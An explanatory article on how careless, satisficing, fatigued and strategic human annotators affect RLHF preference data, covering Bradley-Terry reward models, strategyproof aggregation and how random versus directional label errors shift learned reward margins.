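# Careless, satisficing and fatigued annotators, and how they differ from strategic ones

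## How human comparisons train a language model, and how annotators can fail

Annotators judge the outputs of language models, and developers use these judgments to train or evaluate the models. In the most familiar task, comparison, the annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect these comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless answer. The training method built on them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

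Training a language model on human comparisons depends on annotators doing the task as intended, and often they don't. Some answer without reading, some settle for an answer that seems good enough, and others get tired or hand the work to a chatbot. Theorists have also studied annotators who read carefully and then misreport on purpose to steer the model. Wrong labels from all these annotators look the same in the dataset, even though the remedy depends on why the labels are wrong.

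### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as better. According to Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers use pairs mainly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The mark is relative, so although both answers may be wrong, the pair is still useful if the annotator picked the less wrong one. Many interfaces also ask how much better the preferred answer is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight levels and allowed no tie. Developers commonly reduce these grades to A or B before training, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a confident one.

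The standard pipeline has three stages. First, annotators compare answers. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the annotators would, and tune the language model to write answers that score well. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages before questioning what the annotators' labels measure.

The usual reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a number, its reward r. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

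P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference counts.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each pair pushes the reward of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gave to the recorded choice. In the example, a vote for A pushes with a strength of 0.27 and a vote for B with a strength of 0.73. An unexpected label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one, whether the annotator saw something others had missed or clicked the wrong button.

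The Bradley-Terry model is the canonical choice in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a model of contests between players should turn comparisons of text into reward values, especially when most answers are compared with very few others. The model also has no term for annotators who don't read the answers, so it can't distinguish random clicks from sincere preferences. Suppose 100 people judge one pair and 73 choose A. The fitted difference in reward is about 1 whether the other 27 sincerely preferred B, or only 46 people preferred A and the remaining 54 clicked at random, half of them on each answer.

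In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators never see most of these answers, so biases in their labels can spread to text that nobody has judged. Lambert's examples include prefix bias, where the opening words of an answer have too much influence on the choice, and a preference for long answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

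### Who annotates in 2026

Crowdworkers still do part of this work for the leading developers. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior from a model).

Other annotators are contractors whom specialist vendors recruit, often for their professional knowledge. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") by 科技迷M (2026) describes one of them, a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to automation. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client".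 She seems fairly typical of the people who take these jobs. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent holders of advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who annotate in their off-hours.

A developer that buys data this way is somewhat removed from the people who produce it. Lambert describes a small contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting roughly six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor first agree on long written instructions. Buyers expect to throw out more data from the early batches than from the later ones because of poor quality.

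Ordinary users annotate too, usually without thinking of it as work. A chatbot may show two answers and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from people using ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, among the training data, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It also lists data from vendors and from experienced professionals, but doesn't give the share of each. The same dataset can include contributions from both paid workers and users. Working from leaked documents, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

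Developers now rely less on human judgment in some areas. They can build preference pairs without annotators by having a computer check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. They can also have another language model judge which answer is better, which is called AI feedback. Lambert notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, because human data is expensive and complicated to collect and there is little public information about how to collect it well. He adds that the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

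People are still needed mostly for work that has no automatic test. A program either compiles or fails, but a financial analysis or an advertisement has no comparable test, as 科技迷M explains, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. If an expert writes those criteria carelessly, the carelessness affects every answer that a developer grades by them, which is arguably worse than a few bad labels. Ghafouri and colleagues add that preference data remains central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. These areas often depend on what people find acceptable, which an automatic test cannot determine.

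### Careless, satisficing, fatigued and strategic annotators

A careless annotator answers without reading enough to judge. PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, contains a likely example. One annotator scored a reply that repeated the user's prompt word for word instead of answering it, giving it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, on a scale that runs to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 1 as a correct response to an obvious failure, and the 47 as a sign that the annotator had not read carefully. This is a strong inference, but it rests on the scores.

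A satisficing annotator stops at the first answer that seems acceptable instead of looking for the best one. For example, an annotator might be comparing two pieces of advice on a tenancy dispute. The first is clear and sounds right, so she marks it as better after glancing at the second, which includes a filing deadline that the first omits. She read the first and could defend her choice, but she didn't make the comparison the task required.

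Fatigue is a loss of care or accuracy that builds up with time on the task. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days, it offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users. Afraid that this project would be cancelled too, she rated conversations until she had to sleep. These conditions can cause fatigue, but nobody measured her accuracy, so we don't know how much worse her ratings became.

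A strategic annotator misreports on purpose to move the trained model toward what he or she wants. For example, a contractor who owns shares in a software company might read two answers about accounting programs, see that B is better, and mark A because it recommends his company's product. He may work slowly and attentively, and he would do well on any test of whether he was reading. Formal models of strategic behavior assume an annotator like this, who has a goal for the language model and some idea of how his labels will affect it.

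Two further failures come from outside influence. In anchoring, an annotator's judgment shifts toward a value or suggestion they saw beforehand. In chatbot copying, the annotator submits a language model's answer as their own. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for chatbot copying.

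These categories overlap because they describe different things. Fatigue is a change over time, and it often appears as satisficing or carelessness late in a session. Carelessness and satisficing differ in how much of the work the annotator skips. Only the strategic annotator is defined by a goal for the model. The others may have goals too, such as finishing early or earning more per hour, but those goals do not depend on which answer they choose.

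### Satisficing, from Simon to Krosnick

Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He argued that nobody has the information or computing power to choose the best of all their options, as economic theory then assumed people do. Instead, he said, people set an acceptable level, look through the options one at a time, and stop at the first that reaches it. A house seller, for example, will usually fix a price in advance and take the first offer that meets it, because waiting for the best possible offer has its own costs. On this account, satisficing is a reasonable response to limited time and attention.

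The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys, where it is a problem for data quality. He argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) that a good answer requires respondents to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgment, and translate the judgment into one of the options offered. This work is tiring, and respondents usually gain little from it.

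Krosnick described two degrees of shortcut. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps less thoroughly and tends to take the first option that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment and gives an answer that will look plausible. Typical results are agreeing with whatever the question asserts, endorsing the status quo, giving every item in a list the same rating, or choosing "don't know". The tenancy example above is weak satisficing, while the careless annotator is close to the strong form.

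In his account, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult, their ability is low or their motivation is low. Annotators face a more difficult task when the answers they compare are long, technical or nearly equal in quality. Ability includes knowledge of the subject as well as practice in thinking about it, so a skilled programmer may still satisfice on questions of medical ethics. Motivation depends on whether the person finds the topic important and believes that anyone will use their response, and it tends to fall over the course of a long questionnaire. A contractor paid by the task, working for an unnamed client on a project that may end tomorrow, has little reason to stay motivated.

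The analogy has limits. Krosnick wrote about attitudes, where the respondent has to search memory, while an annotator has both answers on the screen. Most survey respondents also answer once, while an annotator may judge hundreds of pairs in a week. The three conditions are still useful because they call for different remedies. Better pay may restore motivation, but it will not help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the pair.

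### Honest disagreement

Two annotators can read both answers closely and still choose differently. If the question is about a failing marriage, one may prefer a blunt answer and the other a gentle one, and neither has made an error. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can only compromise between their preferences, which is a limitation of the model.

Some apparent disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each then applies their own interpretation faithfully. Having them rate the same item twice will not expose the problem, because each will give the same answer both times. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions or ask annotators how they understood them.

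Repeated items are more informative about annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one annotator had scored the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. They attributed only four to confusion about the task, including the echoed prompt. In 25 cases they concluded that the annotator had no real opinion to report, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases the annotator seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot. Someone scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing balance the first time and evasion the second.

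These annotators may have read every word. They are not careless in the ordinary sense, and they are not disagreeing with anyone. The proportions should be treated with some caution because the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed judgments largely by the content of the exchange. If an annotator's scores for a greeting varied widely, that counted as a non-attitude almost by definition, but an inattentive annotator could have given the same three scores. As evidence against inattention, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, which only test whether a person is reading.

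Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators had also been more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100. Part of that gap may be an artifact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If some of the lenient ratings were sincere, the filter removed an opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering gives a better reward model.

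## How a strategic annotator differs from one who saves effort

Theorists assume that a strategic annotator's payoff depends on how the trained model behaves, while the payoff of an annotator who saves effort depends on pay and tiredness. Many proposed protections against dishonest labels work only on annotators who care how the model behaves.

### The strategic model

In the theory of strategyproof RLHF, each annotator has her own reward function. Her reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as practical detail or warmth, and the weights differ between annotators. She wants the final policy, the rule by which the trained model chooses its answers, to earn a high reward under her own weights. The developer sees only her labels, and she may label as if her weights were different. The developer aims to maximize the average reward over all annotators, which economists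 call social welfare.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy she likes better by labeling from false weights, whatever the other annotators do. False weights include subtle exaggerations of her true weights as well as outright reversals.

Methods that maximize the total of the reported rewards are not strategyproof. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, A's total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Now suppose Ann labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail. Her reported reward for A falls to zero, so A's total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, and the model learns to give B instead. Ann's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero. Methods that protect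 the worst-off annotator can fail in the same way, because Ann can pose as the worst-off.

The harm can be much greater than this. Suppose all the annotators but one care mildly about accuracy, and answer A is accurate. Answer B is full of emoji, which nobody values, but it also contains a little of something the remaining annotator likes. He gets nothing from A, so he labels as if he strongly valued emoji. If his pretended preference slightly outweighs everyone else's mild preferences combined, the model learns to give B. He gains a little, and social welfare falls to almost zero. The case is extreme, since one false report has to outweigh all the honest ones together, but it shows that these methods put no useful limit on the harm a single misreporter can do.

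On a form that offers only A and B, an annotator shows a strong preference by choosing consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who sees a reward difference of 1 between two answers picks the better one 73% of the time, and she can exaggerate her preference by picking it every time. Whether this helps her depends on how the developer combines the labels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary RLHF, where the developer pools all labels and ignores who gave them. They proved that the trained model affects people's welfare, on average, as if it answered each prompt by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice. Nobody gains by lying if annotators always pick the answer they prefer, because a false vote only makes a disliked answer more likely. But if their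 choices are noisy, an annotator who would otherwise pick the better answer 73% of the time gains by picking it every time.

This is more reassuring than the example of Ann and Ben, but it describes a model that reproduces its annotators' votes in proportion on prompts like those they judged, not one that a developer has pushed hard toward the highest-scoring answer. Following a randomly drawn person can also reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. They didn't find this pattern in their four datasets of human choices, where the loss was limited.

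### The price of strategyproofness

In the worst case, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, that is 1%.

The proof uses a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. They showed that if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favorite always wins. A dictatorship can choose an answer that is much worse for the group. For example, suppose that one of five annotators is the dictator. Answer A is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the other four, while answer B is worth 0.99 to him and 1 to each of the others. A wins with a total of about 1, although B would have given 4.99. A strategyproof training method that always did better than 1/k would have to let at least three answers win and could not be a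 dictatorship, so the theorem rules it out. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't remove the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff between incentives for honesty and the quality of the final policy. A method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs improves the terms of the tradeoff by adding assumptions. It works in four steps:

1. The developer estimates each annotator's weights separately, choosing the values that make her recorded labels most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
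2. Around each estimate the developer draws a region that probably contains the weights she labeled from. The region shrinks as she labels more pairs.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across annotators. Since the weights are uncertain, there is a range of possible medians.
4. The developer picks the policy that does best under the least favorable median in that range, which is the pessimistic part.

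Using the median limits what an annotator can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ben wants more warmth, but the median weight on warmth is negative. His own weight is already above the median, so exaggerating it leaves the median unchanged. Claiming to dislike warmth can only hurt him. The protection is approximate because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median close to zero, and he might exploit that. The bound on his gain shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs he labels, so labeling four times as many pairs halves it.

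The method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior independently. That assumption fails in the proof of the 1/k limit, where each answer is its own feature and giving more of one means giving less of another. The developer also needs to know who gave each label and to have many labels from each person. One part of the method's guaranteed error falls as the number of annotators grows, if their preferences come from a common population. Another part is proportional to the number of annotators divided by the square root of the number of labels per person. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many labels from each, which is hard to arrange with short-lived crowdwork contracts.

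### Strategic ratings and annotators who want influence

Misreporting is easiest to see with numerical ratings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare it to strategic voting, where people misstate their preferences to get a better result. In their example, a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it 6. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports. They add that the median is strategyproof only if her sole goal is to move the result toward her true rating.

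Annotators who want influence for its own sake don't meet that condition. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model annotators who report, round after round, the probability that one answer is better, and who want their reports to carry as much weight as possible. After each round the developer learns which answer customers really preferred. It then multiplies each annotator's weight by

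1 − α × (report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small step size. Consider an annotator who believes there is a 60% chance that the outcome will be 1. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 0.9, it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Under squared error the honest report always has the lowest expected penalty.

A crude weighting rule can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which the platform assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. An annotator whose honest report is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if she submits it and 0.6 if she reports 0.8 instead.

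With the squared-error rule, the combined reports become nearly as accurate over time as those of the best single annotator. Simple averaging and the median don't achieve this. In 2024 Hao and Duan also argued that the median encourages annotators to lie, because those who want their report to be chosen will drift toward a common value. In their 2026 analysis, they give a simpler reason for the median's lasting error, which is that it never gives the most accurate annotator full weight, even when everyone is honest.

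The weighting rule depends on an outcome that becomes known later. For questions about traffic, Hao and Duan would use data from road sensors, but they acknowledge that ordinary crowdwork has no equivalent. For example, no later measurement will show which of two replies to a grieving user was kinder. The 2024 simulations also drew the annotators' preferences and the outcomes at random, so they test the mathematics and not how real people behave.

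### The effort model

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast their annotators, who mislabel at random to save effort and don't want to sway the result, with those of Hao and Duan. The 2025 researchers don't assume bad intent, and they name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels.

In this model an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability θ, a number from 0 to 1, and otherwise guesses. If p is the probability that a careful annotator would choose answer A, the chance that this annotator marks A is

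θ × p + (1 − θ) / 2

At θ = 1 she always judges, and at θ = 0 her labels are coin flips. The earlier example of 100 people, 54 of whom clicked at random, fits this model with an average θ of 0.46.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add a version in which the annotator considers every pair, but less sharply. They put θ into the Bradley-Terry formula:

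P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here θ acts like an inverse temperature in physics. The lower θ is, the less the difference in reward affects the choice, and at zero the annotator again chooses at random. The two versions differ on easy pairs. The table gives the chance of choosing the better answer, with θ = 0.6 for both of the less careful annotators.

| Difference in reward | Careful annotator | Guesses on 40% of pairs | Judges every pair less sharply |
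|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (close pair) | 73% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| 6 (obvious pair) | almost 100% | 80% | 97% |

Nobody could distinguish the two less careful annotators on close pairs. The guesser never gets above 80% on obvious pairs, so mistakes there suggest that she hasn't read the answers. Mistakes on close pairs are weak evidence, since careful annotators make many of them too.

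In the golden-questions study, Liu and colleagues treat θ as a choice. The annotator weighs the value of her pay against the cost of effort, and each increase in care costs at least as much as the one before. If she earns a bonus worth 10 to her with probability θ, and effort costs her 8θ², she does best at θ = 0.625. Her best choice falls to about 0.31 if tiredness doubles the cost of effort, and to zero if her pay doesn't depend on quality. Bonus contracts are meant to raise θ by tying pay to checked answers.

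The model is simplified. It keeps θ the same for every pair, so it can't describe an annotator who starts well but gets worse during a session unless θ is allowed to fall. It also assumes that errors have no consistent direction, which excludes habits such as always preferring the longer answer. And annotators don't really choose to lack expertise.

### Strategyproofness and an indifferent annotator

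A training method is strategyproof if honest labels serve an annotator at least as well as false ones. If she doesn't care how the trained model behaves, all labels serve her equally well, so every training method is strategyproof for her, including the ones that Ann and the emoji enthusiast manipulated. But she will prefer random clicks to honest labels, because honest labeling requires reading and clicking at random takes almost no effort.

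The strategic model leaves out effort because it assumes annotators already know which answer they prefer and only have to decide whether to report it. Real annotators have to read both answers to find out. Even an annotator who cares about the model being trained may not bother if her label is one of a million. Aggregating reports by their median could make this slightly worse, since a single report rarely moves the median.

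*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". Knowing the rule gives people the means to steer the model, but they also need a reason to do so.

Strategic annotators and those who save effort affect the same safeguard differently. For example, five annotators might rate how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, when their true preferences are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean and median of these preferences are both 5.

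Suppose the annotator who wants 7 is strategic and reports 10. The mean rises to 5.6, closer to what he wants. The median stays at 5 because his rating was already above it.

Now suppose everyone reports honestly except the two who want 3 and 4. They are in a hurry and accept the form's default of 8. The reports are 8, 8, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 6.8 and a median of 7. The median, which protected the rating from one strategic annotator, has moved further than the mean, because two people have crossed from below the middle to above it. They have also pushed the result away from what they want, which no competent strategic annotator would do.

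### Three tests for telling them apart

Someone who manages annotators can ask whether an annotator gains from the trained model's behavior, whether their labels change with pay or checking, and whether their errors favor one outcome. The table gives the expected answers, based on the two models and the example.

| Annotator | Gains from the model's behavior? | Labels improve with pay or checking? | Errors favor one outcome? |
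|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in a product the model may recommend | Yes | Little | Yes, the product |
| Guesses to finish sooner | No | Yes | No |
| Accepts a default to finish sooner | No | Usually | Yes, the default |
| Reads carefully but lacks the knowledge | No | No | Sometimes |

Evidence that an annotator stands to gain has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from a declaration of interests. What the annotator knows also matters. Katya, the Mercor contractor who knew the buyer only as "the client", could hardly have planned to influence that company's model. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know the voting rule or how others will vote, but they warn that nobody can count on such ignorance. Looking for a gain is a weak test for ordinary users, because nearly all of them gain something from a chatbot that suits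 them and few are scheming.

The developer needs an experiment to measure the effect of pay and checking. It can randomly assign closer checking or a bonus for accuracy to some batches and compare them with similar batches. A guesser should improve. The shareholder was already reading, so his labels should stay much the same unless the checks happen to cover pairs that mention his product. However, labels may also stay the same because the annotator doesn't know the subject.

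The developer can sort the errors by content to check whether they favor one side. Suppose an expert reviews a batch of pairs in which exactly one answer recommends the shareholder's product, and finds 40 wrong labels. If the expert preferred each kind of answer equally often, about half of a guesser's errors should favor the product. If 36 of the 40 do, guessing is a poor explanation.

Errors that lean in one direction still don't prove that an annotator is strategic. Ghafouri and colleagues found in two datasets that annotators' inconsistency was "systematic and directionally biased", and nobody suggests that those annotators were trying to steer a model. An annotator who sincerely prefers blunt answers will also seem to err in one direction if the expert prefers gentle ones. Copying a chatbot can also skew an annotator's labels toward that chatbot's biases.

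Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, distinguish two kinds of cheating. In the first, which they call naive, the annotator answers some tasks honestly and guesses or copies a chatbot on the rest. In the second, the annotator does the work and then combines their own answer with the chatbot's, for example by reporting "yes" whenever either answer is yes. They regard such schemes as impractical and closer to malice than to saving effort. An annotator who has already done the careful work saves no effort by distorting the result, so doing so suggests another motive.

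### Calculating about pay, indifferent to the model

The hardest annotator to classify is one who thinks carefully about money but doesn't care what the model learns. Researchers often call this person strategic too. In the golden-questions study, Liu and colleagues use the word for an annotator's choice of how much effort to make. Hao and Duan (2026) describe workers as seeking "influence or payment", which puts both motives into one formula. Their examples include workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who falsely claim to have experience or own a device. These workers are dishonest, but their aim is to get better-paid work rather than to influence the model.

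Annotators who save effort are not strategic by the definition used here, because they have no goal for the trained model. Combining answers by their median or using a strategyproof training method therefore gives them no reason to read the material, whereas a change in pay may alter their work within a day.

Her errors need not be random, however, because she will give whatever answer the payment scheme rewards. Hao and Duan show that when a platform estimates reliability from agreement, workers can raise their apparent reliability by siding with the majority. If she expects most people to choose the longer answer, she chooses it too, even when she thinks the shorter one is better. The resulting labels look reliable but lean in one direction, and they hide the disagreement the developer was paying to learn about. On the three tests, she gains nothing from the model's behavior, her labels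 respond strongly to pay, and her errors favor one outcome. She can be identified by changing the payment scheme. If the developer starts rewarding agreement with an expert who likes short answers, her preference for long ones should disappear.

The classification becomes less useful if someone else is paying her. If a company bribes an indifferent annotator to favor its product, her errors serve the company's goal for the model, even though she has no such goal herself. The developer then has to treat her labels like the shareholder's, although her motive is still money and a better offer might win her back.

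## What each kind of error does to the reward model

An annotator's motive affects the reward model only through the errors the annotator makes. Errors that fall evenly on both answers weaken the preference the reward model learns, while errors that favor one kind of answer can reverse it.

### Three kinds of error on one pair

Suppose annotators compare two answers, and the shorter one is slightly better. Of those who read both carefully, 60% choose the shorter answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41.

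Now suppose that 30% of the labels come from people who click at random, making independent errors that are unrelated to the content of the pair or to anyone else's mistakes. The careful annotators contribute 0.7 × 60 = 42 percentage points of support for the shorter answer, and the random clicks add half of 30, or 15. Support falls to 57% and the fitted difference to 0.28. The shorter answer still wins, as it would with any share of random clicks below 100%, because they pull support toward 50% but never past it.

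Suppose instead that the same 30% always choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. This is a shared error. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting. Support for the shorter answer now comes only from the careful annotators and totals 42%. The fitted difference is −0.32, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

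The preference on this pair reverses once more than one label in six comes from the length habit, because at that point the shorter answer's share falls from 60% to 50%. Clearer pairs are harder to reverse. If 73% of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer, about 32% of the labels must come from the length habit, and if 95% prefer it, about 47% must. But close pairs are common. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that most preference data show only a weak preference for the chosen answer.

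On pairs where the longer answer is better, the length habit raises support for the better answer from 60% to 72%, and the fitted difference from 0.41 to 0.94. A reward model can fit both kinds of pair exactly by giving 0.31 for being the better answer and 0.63 for being the longer one (0.31 + 0.63 = 0.94, and 0.31 − 0.63 = −0.32). Length then counts twice as much as quality. A developer who tests this reward model mainly on pairs where the longer answer is better will not notice this problem.

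*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly analyzes annotators who favor answers that agree with the user. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create a reward for agreement. Whether the reward model favors or penalizes agreement depends on annotators' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer in those pairs. In the length example, with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the corresponding average is the same 0.63.

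On a single pair, directed errors have the same effect as shared ones. If a strategic annotator wants a wordier model and supplies 30% of the labels, support for the shorter answer is again 42%. But the two kinds of error can affect different pairs. A length habit affects every pair whose answers differ noticeably in length, whereas the shareholder in the previous section misreports only when his product comes up. If 1% of the pairs mention the product and he labels 30% of those, his false labels make up at most 0.3% of the dataset. They can still reverse which answer is preferred in close pairs about his product, while barely changing the overall error rate.

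### Why more labels cure only random errors

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several per pair and take the majority. With five independent labels from careful annotators, the majority favors the better answer 68% of the time. This falls to 63% if 30% of labels are random, and to 35% if 30% always favor the longer answer and the longer answer is worse.

| Labels per pair | 30% random | 30% always for the longer answer |
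|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 5 | 63% | 35% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |

The table gives the chance that the majority picks the better, shorter answer. Extra labels make the majority more likely to match what most annotators would say. That is still the better answer if the errors are random, but if the errors favor length, extra labels make the majority more likely to pick the worse, longer one.

Random errors make labeling more expensive. When 30% of labels are random, the lead over 50% falls from 10 points to 7. The number of labels needed is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so it roughly doubles, and eleven of these labels do as well as five careful ones.

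The same averaging happens without a vote, because a reward model combines evidence from many similar pairs. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free label. The results followed the same trend as with noise-free labels, but slightly less tightly. The paper's theory also predicts this, but only with more comparisons.

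*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a formula for the shift that averaging can't remove. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators whose support for an answer has shifted by δ, total support shifts by f × δ, however many labels are collected. In the example, f is 0.3 and δ is −60 points, because support among people who always choose the longer answer is zero instead of 60%. Total support therefore falls by 18 points. The paper is about distressed annotators who might come to prefer comforting answers, which it presents as a hypothesis and does not measure.

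They also separate this shift from correlation between annotators, which does a different kind of damage. People who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may make similar judgments, and then each extra person adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of annotators by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the data are worth about 48 independent annotators. Correlation alone doesn't move the expected result, but it makes the result much less certain than the headcount suggests. The 0.1 is only an illustration, as nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

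In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the most common label of three annotators raised this to 77%. If each annotator had an independent 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every pair, a majority of three would agree 81% of the time. The shortfall could come from shared errors, or from a mixture of easy and very close pairs, because voting adds little when everyone already agrees or when the choice is nearly a coin toss.

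Majority voting also hides how close the two answers in a pair were. With 101 labels per pair and 30% random clicks, 92% of the majority labels favor the better answer. A reward model trained only on these majority labels would learn a reward difference of about 2.5, six times the true 0.41. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models made almost as decisive predictions when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not solve this.

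### Why random errors still shrink the margin

More labels let a developer estimate the 57% more precisely, but they don't bring it back to 60%. The reward margin, which is the difference between the rewards of the better and worse answers, stays too small unless the developer knows the share of random labels and corrects for it in training.

The table shows the fitted margin in favor of the better answer. A negative margin means that the reward model prefers the worse one.

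| Support among careful annotators | All careful | 30% random | 30% for the longer answer, shorter is better | 30% for the longer answer, longer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.94 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 3.37 |
| almost 100% | 6.00 | 1.72 | 0.84 | 6.36 |

Random labels shrink large margins most. If 30% of labels are random, even an answer that every careful reader prefers gets only 85% support, a margin of 1.73. Margins of 3 and 6 become 1.49 and 1.72, so the reward model barely distinguishes a poor answer from a terrible one.

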